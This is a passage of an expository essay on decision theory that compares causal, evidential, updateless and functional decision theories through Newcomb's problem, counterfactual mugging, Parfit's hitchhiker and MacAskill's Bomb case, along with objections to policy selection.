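A defender can reply that the theory isn't at fault just because another rule produces a better total. To stay in Eden, Eve has to refuse some piece that would have given her more apple without any loss. A critic who thinks she chose irrationally should be able to say which choice was irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues add that people only make individual decisions at particular times. They think that a further requirement on the whole sequence couldn't move anyone to act, and that decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing an agent whose every choice is rational.

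This seems to be the best answer to Meacham, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened if Eve could bind herself. But the defender then has to say that Eve can be perfectly rational while foreseeing that her choices will add up to −9, when a simple rule would have kept her close to 1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that this leaves her in much the same position as people with circular preferences, who will pay to trade A for B, B for C, and C for A again. Philosophers usually treat circular preferences as clearly irrational, yet there is nothing obviously wrong with Eve's preferences. The paper examines binding as one possible solution and leaves open whether it works.

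The defender can also say, with Gibbard and Harper, that such situations reward irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues deliberately borrow this language for Eve. It suits her case less well than Newcomb's, though. Eve has to leave because of the pieces she accepts, and nobody in Eden is predicting her choices or rewarding anyone's way of thinking.

For cases with a predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as one where the predictor enriches only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. This wouldn't count in favour of the alphabetical rule, because we already know it gives bad advice elsewhere. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide, and anyone can take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what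 the defender of CDT was supposed to prove.

A defender of CDT can still appeal to the independent argument that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. That idea favours the two-boxer in at least one respect, since the one-boxer did nothing to put the million in the box. *Richness and rationality* argues that "why ain'cha rich?" doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. Followers of CDT do worse in Newcomb's problem, but people who disagree about what a choice can be credited with will disagree about whether this is a fault.

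### Adding binding acts before and after the toss

Even if Meacham is wrong to reject the Binding Principle, the principle may not cover every problem in which a classical agent does badly. We can check by adding one of his binding acts for every strategy at each choice point. If the bad result disappears, the principle excuses it, but if it remains, the principle doesn't apply, because the result also affects agents who can bind themselves.

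The hitchhiker has a choice in the desert, when she decides what to tell the driver. She can bind herself there to pay on arrival. Like signing the notary's contract, this is the better choice under either theory, so her problem is solved. The same is true in the counterfactual mugging if the agent can bind herself on Sunday, before Omega makes its forecast.

If her first choice comes on Tuesday, after the forecast but before she learns how the coin landed, only EDT recommends the binding act. A CDT agent turns it down, so she would lose Omega's prize whether or not she could bind herself, and the principle does not excuse CDT. Similarly, the program facing retro blackmail has the chance to bind itself and refuses.

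In Nesov's original problem, the agent learns everything at once, and her only choice comes after the coin lands tails. Paying is worth −$100 to her and refusing is worth $0. Every strategy has her either pay or refuse, so any binding act we add is also worth −$100 or $0. The highest value is still $0, so she refuses under both theories.

| Problem | First choice point | CDT agent with binding acts | EDT agent with binding acts |
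|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | First offer | Binds herself to stop | Binds herself to stop |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | In the desert | Binds herself to pay | Binds herself to pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, Sunday | Before the forecast | Binds herself to pay | Binds herself to pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, Tuesday | After the forecast, before she learns the toss | Declines to bind herself | Binds herself to pay |
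| Counterfactual mugging, Nesov's version | After tails | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |

A defender might object that Nesov's agent must have made other choices before she met Omega, so the decision tree should start earlier. Meacham seems to allow something like this when he lets an EDT agent bind herself before she sees the transparent boxes, although she has nothing to decide until she sees them. Since a strategy covers every possible decision problem, one of the binding acts available last year would have committed Nesov's agent to paying Omega, even if she had never imagined such a deal.

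Whether she would have chosen it depends on which deals she thought likely. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents "No-mega", a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose she expects to meet one of the two, with probability p that it will be No-mega. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 as a policy, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. She should bind herself to pay only if p is below about 33%.

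Starting the tree earlier won't help if the agent had no earlier choice to make. Suppose someone first switches on a program just after the toss, with the terms of the deal and the result already in its memory. The program has no earlier choice point where we could add a binding act, so we can't use the Binding Principle to excuse its refusal to pay.

But refusing to pay may not need an excuse. Meacham thinks "why ain'cha rich?" works only against an agent who expects one act to leave her richer and then chooses another. He considers an agent whose first beliefs already include what is in Newcomb's boxes, and says that the argument doesn't apply to her, because she never expected to gain by taking only one. The new program never expected to gain by paying Omega, because it has known since it started that the coin landed tails. A critic who thinks it should pay has to explain why the odds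 before the toss should matter to it, when it never had a reason to believe them.

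## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Under Meacham's own rule, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do. The rule belongs to a family of theories that require no actual binding. These theories use policy selection, in which an agent works out which policy is best, using the probabilities she held before she observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for her situation. She can do the whole calculation after the coin has landed, so she needs neither a commitment device nor a plan made in advance.

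### From a list of policies to an act

Policy selection takes four steps:

1. List every policy she could follow.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each policy with the probabilities she held before observing anything.
3. Pick the policy with the highest value.
4. Look up the act that this policy assigns to what she has actually observed, and perform it.

A classical agent who has observed x compares acts, and gives each act this value:

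EU(act, given x) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, if act, given x) × U(outcome)

An agent who selects policies gives each policy π this value:

EU(π) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, if π) × U(outcome)

She then performs π(x), the act that the best policy assigns to her observation x. She uses x only to look up this act, not to score the policies.

In the counterfactual mugging, both kinds of agent can work from the same table.

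| | Probability before the toss | Probability after tails | Result for someone who would pay | Result for someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1 | −$100 | $0 |

Both agents value refusing at $0, but they value paying differently. The classical agent uses the probabilities after tails, so paying is worth −$100, while the agent who selects policies uses the probabilities before the toss, so paying is worth $4,950. She looks up "tails" in the better policy, finds "pay", and hands over the $100. She knows as well as the classical agent does that the coin landed tails and that she will never receive the $10,000.

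She has made two changes to the classical method, and she needs both. If she compared policies but used the probabilities after tails, the policy of paying would be worth −$100. If she kept the earlier probabilities but counted only the causal effects of the payment itself, paying would have an expected cost of $50, just as signing the contract on Tuesday did for a CDT agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the same point in general terms: to act as she would have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and stop conditioning on what she has seen.

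For most everyday decisions, the two methods give the same advice. Suppose someone looks at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella. What happens to her under a clear sky doesn't depend on what she would have done under a dark one, so the value of her policy splits into a separate term for each observation:

EU(π) = sum over observations of P(x) × EU(π(x), given x)

When the payoff for each observation depends only on the act chosen for that observation, an agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as a classical agent does. In the counterfactual mugging, the payoff for heads includes a prize that depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, so the agent can't choose the best act for tails without considering the payoff for heads.

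Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who updates first, because "update, then choose the best act" is one of the policies she can select, but the reverse isn't always possible. Selecting a policy therefore never does worse than updating first, judged by the probabilities the agent held before the update. It can do worse judged by the probabilities she holds afterward, since after tails the agent who selected a policy is $100 poorer than the agent who updated first.

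### Four policies for transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the second box holds the million or is empty, and in each case she can take one box or both, so she has four possible policies. The predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the million, and is right 99% of the time.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value before she looks |
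|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

A classical agent takes both boxes whatever she sees, a policy worth $11,000. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full and take it when the second box is empty. The predictor responds only to what she would do if the second box were full, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when it is empty.

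The predictor can be much less accurate than this. Taking one full box is part of the best policy once the predictor's accuracy passes roughly 50.03%, the same threshold as for paying the driver in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two problems differently because one story draws attention to the money in the box and the other to death in the desert.

If the predictor filled the second box whenever it expected the agent to take only one box, a contrary agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second was empty and both when it was full. Meacham avoids this by barring such agents from the game. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast how she would respond to seeing a full box. Her policy specifies that response whether or not she ever sees one, so she can't falsify the forecast by reacting to it.

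Policy selection also doesn't mean always refusing to give in. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that she will pay. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay.

Pay if blackmailed: −$1,000

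Refuse if blackmailed: −$1,000,000 × e

She should refuse if the error rate e is below 0.1%, and pay if it is above. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so under their theory she should refuse. She should do so even when she is holding the letter, knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and will lose the million by refusing. This seems harder to accept than the counterfactual mugging, where following the best policy costs at most $100.

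### A card game for two good reasoners

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, devised a card game in which the other player has no special powers of prediction. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to your opponent, who is in another room. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and you lose p² dollars. The opponent loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, and so does best by giving an honest estimate. You play only once.

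Suppose you draw a low card. If you show it, the opponent states a probability of zero and you lose nothing. If you hide it, you lose p² dollars, so a classical agent of either kind shows it. But an opponent who follows this reasoning will conclude that a hidden card is high, so an agent who shows low cards loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high one.

Show the card if it is low: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

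Never show the card: (0.5)² × $1 = $0.25

Showing every card also costs 50 cents on average. Showing low cards only some of the time is still worse than never showing them. If you show low cards with probability s, a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − s), and your average loss is 1/(4 − 2s) dollars. The loss rises from 25 cents when you never show a low card to 50 cents when you always do.

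Hiding a low card costs you 25 cents for certain. In exchange, you would have lost 75 cents less if you had drawn a high card. As with Omega's $100, the benefit falls in a case you can already rule out. Here, though, the opponent only has to think clearly about how someone like you would play, without scanning your brain or copying your code. Salespeople, employers and negotiators draw conclusions from silence in much the same way.

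But the opponent has to judge you correctly. If they assume that everyone shows low cards, they will take your hidden card for a high one, and never showing will cost you a dollar every time. More generally, suppose they state the same probability p for any hidden card, whatever your policy. Never showing then costs p² dollars, while showing low cards costs half as much on average. Hiding is the better policy only if their estimate would have differed had your policy differed.

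### What would change along with the choice

An agent who compares policies still has to decide what else would be different if she followed another one. On a causal view, she changes only what her policy physically causes. Alternatively, she can change everything that runs or predicts the same decision procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the alternative with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither influences the other, but if both work properly, both display 7,336. Both displays depend on the same sum, so anyone who imagines a different result has to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because painting one green would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection through a shared calculation "subjunctive dependence", or, more plainly, logical dependence.

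A good predictor's reasoning matches the agent's, much as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer. If an agent takes this logical dependence into account, then when she imagines taking both of Newcomb's boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. She can do this without having to believe that her choice affects the past. In the smoking problem, the lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so she can imagine smoking without imagining a different chance of cancer.

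Logical dependence and not updating are separate ideas, though people often conflate them because the best-known theories combine them. MacDermott and colleagues separate them with a diagram called a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable, such as the agent's act, the forecast and the money, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second point for each variable to represent its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule.

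In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision rule to her act and on to the money. Another route runs from her decision rule through the forecast to the money. The theories differ in where they step in:

- CDT sets the act by hand and cuts the arrow that leads to it from the decision rule. The forecast stays as it was.
- EDT treats the act as evidence about the decision rule, and so about the forecast. If the agent has already seen the forecast, as with transparent boxes, her act can't tell her anything more about it.
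- An updateless theory varies the decision rule itself and ignores the observation, so both routes to the money stay open.

The other distinction arises in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where two programs get their decision rules from the same source code. If changing one program's rule means physically changing that program, the other program stays the same, because the code is only a common cause of both. If it means that the code itself would work differently wherever it runs, the copy's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that uses the second meaning "logical-causal".

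An agent can therefore use evidence, physical causes or logical dependence, and can update or not, which makes six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Logical dependence with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
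| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Logical dependence without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent's choice with the transparent boxes depends on whether she updates, and her choice against her copy depends on how she imagines alternatives. She can refuse to update without respecting logical dependence, and vice versa. Updateless CDT leaves the $1,000 behind but defects against the copy. Refusing to update can't make a difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players observe nothing before they choose. An agent who updates and respects logical dependence cooperates with the copy but takes both transparent boxes.

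This is also why updateless CDT still gives in to retro blackmail. It compares whole policies but treats the forecast made from the program's original code as fixed, so the policy of paying still looks cheaper. A program that also accounted for logical dependence would expect the researcher's copy to reach the same conclusion it does, so it would refuse.

Updateless CDT's success in Newcomb's problem seems just as fragile. The agent takes one box because the graph has an arrow from her decision rule to the forecast. If the predictor had relied on her genes or on an old copy of her code, a physical graph would show an earlier cause of both her decision rule and the forecast, and varying the rule would leave the forecast unchanged. Likewise, in the card game, an agent who takes her opponent's estimate as fixed will show a low card even if she evaluates the policy before the draw.

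### Meacham, Dai, and functional decision theory

Meacham calls his proposal cohesive decision theory. It scores comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent could possibly face:

CoEU(strategy) = sum over possible worlds of initial P(world, if strategy) × initial U(world)

The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present decision problem. That problem includes her current beliefs, so what she has learned still affects what she does, but not which strategy is best. Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, Meacham's doesn't require her to have made an earlier commitment. Nor does she need willpower in Meacham's sense, since paying Omega is what the rule now prescribes.

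Meacham acknowledges that the rule has some odd results. He describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The strategy "go, and don't drink" scores higher than any strategy of staying at home, because the score measures how good a strategy would be if she kept to it. Under cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go to the bar. Strotz's consistent planner would stay at home, because going is best only if she doesn't drink, and she expects to drink.

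Cohesive decision theory has an evidential and a causal version, and the causal version doesn't take logical dependence into account. Under the causal version, an agent should do what a CDT agent would have bound herself to do at the start of her life. An agent who follows it would therefore take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor made its forecast before she was born.

Logical dependence is central to updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Dai's agent regards itself as an algorithm that receives an input and returns an output. It considers what the world would be like if the algorithm returned a given act on the input just received, and uses its original probabilities to do so. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should vary the output of its algorithm and not just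 its physical act.

In 2010, Dai pointed out a problem with his first version, which chose an output for one input at a time. Suppose Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. The copy with the number 1 considers what would happen if its algorithm returned A on input 1. That depends on what the algorithm returns on input 2, which is left unspecified. The copy therefore has no reason to prefer A to B, and if both copies break the tie in the same way, they get nothing.

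Dai corrected this by having the agent choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. "A on 1, B on 2" pays both copies $10, as does "B on 1, A on 2", while "always A" and "always B" pay nothing. The copies run the same algorithm, so they settle on the same mapping even if they have to break a tie between the two that pay. Each copy then applies the mapping to its own number, so one chooses A and the other chooses B.

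Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, resembles CDT. But where a CDT agent varies her physical act, an FDT agent varies the output of her decision function, along with everything that logically depends on it. When she observes something, she varies what the function returns for that observation and still considers worlds that conflict with it, which a CDT agent would rule out. On seeing a full box, for example, she asks what would follow if her function returned "take both" in response to a full box. She concludes that the predictor would have foreseen this and that she would probably be looking at an empty box.

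Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT chooses one output at a time, like Dai's first version of updateless decision theory. They prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Dai's problem with the numbered copies is one of these. MacDermott and colleagues find updateless decision theory and FDT hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, though both seem intended to capture the same kind of dependence.

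FDT also offers a substitute for the resolve that philosophers discuss in cases of temptation. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but each visit she skips is worth $1,000 to her. A CDT agent sees that today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones, so she skips it, and she reasons the same way every week. An FDT agent treats next week's decision as another run of the same function. If the function returns "go", she goes a few dozen times, which costs her tens of thousands of dollars, and gains a million. This works only if the two decisions don't differ in a way that matters. An agent who notices that she is unusually tired tonight may be able to skip the gym without concluding that she will always skip it.

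In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly against other decision theories, and also reports that it performs well on some classical problems from game theory. Topper would adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility until a better one comes along. Such competition can show which agents prosper, but defenders of CDT don't accept prospering as proof of rationality.

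### If the algorithm had given another answer

All theories that rely on logical dependence require the agent to work out what would follow from a mathematical impossibility, and there is no agreed method for doing this. Topper illustrates the problem with a decision function f that returns b when given problem x. To find out whether b is best, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) were c. But f is deterministic, so f(x) = c is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159.

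Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way around this problem. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is something she could do. But the predictor is predicting the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is impossible for the original reason.

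Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make the idea precise. The first draws a graph with a point for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Someone then has to find all those things. The same algorithm may be running elsewhere in another programming language, or in disguise, and many agents will have only a rough model of it. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, the sum is easy:

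Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, but only because the problem states the 80% figure. There is no general procedure for deriving such a figure from a detailed description of the world that represents the opponent as a collection of molecules.

The second attempt searches for mathematical proofs instead of using a graph. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that if the algorithm chose a certain policy, that outcome would follow. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. The procedure finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the algorithm would also refuse and the researcher would hold back the virus. So it returns "refuse" without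 having to be told where the copies are.

The procedure can go wrong when it can prove that an algorithm won't choose some policy, because in logic anything follows from a false assumption. Suppose an algorithm always chooses "low", although "high" would bring 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The procedure can prove that the algorithm doesn't choose "medium", so it can also prove that if the algorithm chose "medium", it would get 3. Depending on the order in which the procedure checks the policies, it may recommend "medium" as the best.

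The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it won't choose a given policy, it would conclude that the policy leads to the best outcome and choose it, which would contradict the proof. So if the mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists. But the procedure needs unlimited computing power, and it can't handle chance, where the agent wants the best average result rather than a guaranteed one. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to make sense of "what would happen".

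They also describe a game in which the proof-searching agent does badly even though its reasoning works as intended. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. It would have done better if it had been unable to predict the human. Policy selection helps an agent when others adjust to its policy, but in this game the agent adjusts to the human.

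Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of such impossible suppositions, but they think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that understands its own code may be able to prove what it will do.

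MacDermott and colleagues also see a problem of evidence. A CDT agent can in principle learn the effects of acts by running a trial that assigns acts at random to similar agents, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign decision rules. For FDT, it would have to change an algorithm's output, but no experimenter can make every existing instance of an algorithm return something it doesn't return. As of 2023, MacDermott and colleagues could not say how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know, even in principle.

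MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. It needs only the correlations between agents' decision rules and their outcomes, which anyone can collect by watching similar agents. An agent who had seen how Omega treats others would notice that those with a rule of paying gain $4,950 on average, and she would pay. She would also refuse the evidential blackmail that an ordinary EDT agent gives in to, because those who refuse lose far less on average. They think the two theories disagree only on problems that philosophers already consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. But if an agent is already certain which rule she will follow, every other rule has probability zero, and she can't calculate how she would fare given that she followed it.

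## Does a commitment one never made give a reason to act?

An agent can use policy selection to work out what she would have bound herself to do, but this doesn't explain why she should do it if she never bound herself. When Omega asks for the $100, the coin has already landed tails, and she has promised nothing. The usual argument for paying anyway appeals to precommitment. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument when discussing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, writing that if it is rational to precommit to something, "it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one has precommitted".

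Applied to the counterfactual mugging, the argument runs:

1. Before the toss, it would have been rational for the agent to bind herself to pay after tails.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is rational to do it when the time comes, bound or not.
3. So it is rational for her to pay.

Defenders of CDT and EDT can accept premise 1 for an agent who could have signed before Omega made its forecast, since the contract was then worth $4,950 under either theory. They dispute premise 2, the step from what someone should arrange to what she should do. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this step by saying that, for practical purposes, the action itself is what matters. Omega forecasts whether she will pay, and its forecast is the same whether a contract or her own reasoning leads her to do so.

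As worded, though, premise 2 is too broad. Suppose a rich friend offers someone $1,000 to sign an enforceable contract to stand in the rain for an hour. She should sign, but without the contract she would have no reason to stand in the rain. Her friend pays her for signing, regardless of what she would do without a contract. The word "predictably" rules out this case. The principle is plausible only when the benefit comes from someone's prediction of the act, because then a person who will perform it is treated the same whether or not she is bound.

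### Arguments from information and utility

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two supporting arguments starts from a standard principle in economics, that a fully rational agent never expects new information to leave her worse off. But an EDT agent with transparent boxes expects looking to lower the value of her choice from $990,000 to $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor foresees that she will wear it. An agent who acts as she would have precommitted to act does not need the blindfold, because she takes only the full box even when she can see that it is full.

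This argument works better against EDT than against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she expects to lose nothing by looking. A better theory also probably would not remove every such case. In Soares and Fallenstein's game with the numbers from 0 to 10, the agent that could simulate its human opponent would also have gained from a blindfold, if the human knew it was wearing one.

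The other argument appeals directly to utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is what makes the arguments from precommitment and information persuasive. They argue that followers of FDT get more of what they want, so anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows it. If another theory were correct, parents would have a reason to keep their daughter from learning it.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) answers that what a parent should hope for depends on the world the daughter lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, the parent would hope she followed any other theory. In a less contrived example, a parent who knows what is in Newcomb's opaque box when the daughter doesn't would hope she takes both boxes, whatever is inside. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* describes a demon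 who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. Followers of FDT would miss out, but that wouldn't show that their theory is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree about such demons. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment would depend only on actions, yet an FDT agent would always lose, while a CDT agent might not.

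Followers of FDT may also do badly in some versions of Newcomb's problem. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to treat the correlation like the one between smoking and the lesion, and recommends taking both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, describes how to set up Newcomb's problem without a fantastic predictor. It concludes that if "why ain'cha rich?" is an objection to CDT there, it is equally an objection to FDT. An appeal to utility therefore supports FDT only when the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

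### Acting on a contract nobody signed

The simplest objection to paying Omega in the counterfactual mugging is that the agent never committed to paying. In Newcomb's problem, the lack of a commitment hardly matters. If an agent takes one box as though she had committed to it, the predictor has usually foreseen this and filled the box, so it is as if she had been committed all along. In the counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, she can act as though she had never committed, which is true, and she loses nothing by it. People who take one box often say that rational agents should win and shouldn't be attached to any particular way of reasoning, and she can use the same argument to justify keeping her $100.

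The objection gets harder to dismiss as the stakes rise. Suppose Omega would have saved the agent's life after heads, but only if she would let it cut off her hand after tails. Many people would accept those terms in advance. But someone who first hears of them after tails, and whose life is in no danger, will want a better reason to give up her hand than that she would have agreed to the terms beforehand.

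One reply is that a reader who has never met Omega can decide in advance how to respond, while heads and tails are both still possible. At that point, a policy of paying after tails has an expected value $4,950 higher than a policy of refusing. If the reader adopts the policy of paying and later meets Omega after tails, she has already allowed for that result, so it gives her no new reason to change her mind.

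This is a good reason to prepare for future deals, but it doesn't help an agent who is already in the middle of one when she first considers the question. Defenders of paying sometimes respond that evolution, learning or a designer has shaped how every agent decides, and that this shaping is a kind of planning ahead. But a designer who already knew the coin had landed tails would have had no reason to build an agent that pays.

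Each side also accuses the other of arguing in a circle. The average of $4,950 includes the prize after heads, but the agent is asking why she should count a prize she knows she can't win. Leaving the prize out assumes that she should judge only by what is still possible, so neither calculation can be used to show that it is the right one.

### Parfit on rational irrationality

Parfit's position, often called rational irrationality, gives a more general reason to reject premise 2. He holds that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the resulting acts are still irrational. The man who became disposed to ignore a blackmailer's threats had good reason to do so, but he still acts irrationally if he then lets the blackmailer kill them both over a coconut.

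A reason to become a person who pays Omega needn't be a reason to pay, just as a reason to acquire a belief needn't be evidence that the belief is true. If someone with a reliable brain scanner offered a million dollars to anyone who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it would be worth acquiring the belief by hypnosis, but the money would be no evidence that Paris was in Ohio.

A critic can reply that a belief about Paris has to match the facts, whatever the believer would gain from holding it, whereas acts are meant to serve the agent's aims. It is therefore odd to call a way of acting irrational when it serves those aims best. But Parfit can accept that acts should serve the agent's aims and say that this means choosing the best of the acts now open to her. After tails, keeping the $100 serves her aims better than giving it away.

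Threats show how demanding premise 2 is. Suppose a government could have deterred an enemy from invading by building a machine that would destroy the world if the enemy invaded. It didn't build the machine, but it has a button that would do the same thing. The enemy predicts that nobody will press the button, and invades. Premise 2 implies that the government should press it, even though conquest, while terrible, would be better than everyone's death. A defender of the premise can reply that an enemy who predicts reliably wouldn't have invaded a government that would press the button, but this doesn't settle what a government should do once the invasion has begun.

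### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs her $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice will affect nothing else.

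Under CDT and EDT, the agent should take Right and lose $100, while under FDT she should take Left. Let D be how bad death is for her, in dollars, and suppose the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb.

Take Left on seeing a bomb: −D × 10^(−24)

Take Right on seeing a bomb: about −$100

Taking Left is the better policy unless death is worse for the agent than losing 10^26 dollars. Even if death were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy would cost her a trillionth of a dollar on average. Someone who would take Left will almost certainly find no bomb there and keep her $100, but the agent in the story does see a bomb.

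MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring her should take the best one. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy it, and FDT doesn't. Many philosophers share his reaction. Schwarz, who reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls taking Left "insane", according to Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. (LessWrong is the online forum where Dai and Nesov published their ideas.)

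Some readers tried to avoid the conclusion by arguing that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. In MacAskill's case, the predictor simulated the agent, but what the simulation saw is unspecified. If it also saw a bomb, an agent who would take Left is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real agent $100. Schmied blocks this reply by rewriting the case so that the predictor only has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and needn't simulate her.

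Other defenders attack Guaranteed Payoffs. The hitchhiker in the city is certain that paying the driver will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her nothing, so the principle forbids her to pay. It also rules out some good bets. Suppose a reliable predictor offers an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, with nothing to enforce payment, and will honour a win only for someone who would pay after a loss. Being willing to pay is worth 50 cents per bet on average. But a person who has just lost knows that paying will cost her $1. If she follows the principle, she will refuse, so the predictor never pays her when she wins. These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but they don't refute it, because MacAskill can say that it is good to be someone who pays and still wrong to pay.

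Abram Demski, who worked on *Understanding Trust*, replies in a comment on MacAskill's essay that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Bomb's description includes a predictor, two possible forecasts and an error rate, so it also covers all the people who go through the same set-up and see no bomb. Taking Left is the best policy when judged by the probabilities that define the problem.

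MacAskill objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her earlier probabilities favour avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that choosing whichever she prefers after tasting both is also a policy, and that it scores better by her earlier probabilities than choosing avocado whatever happens. This answers the sandwich case, but the case of the woman looking at the bomb is harder, because the policy that is best on average kills her and gives her nothing in return.

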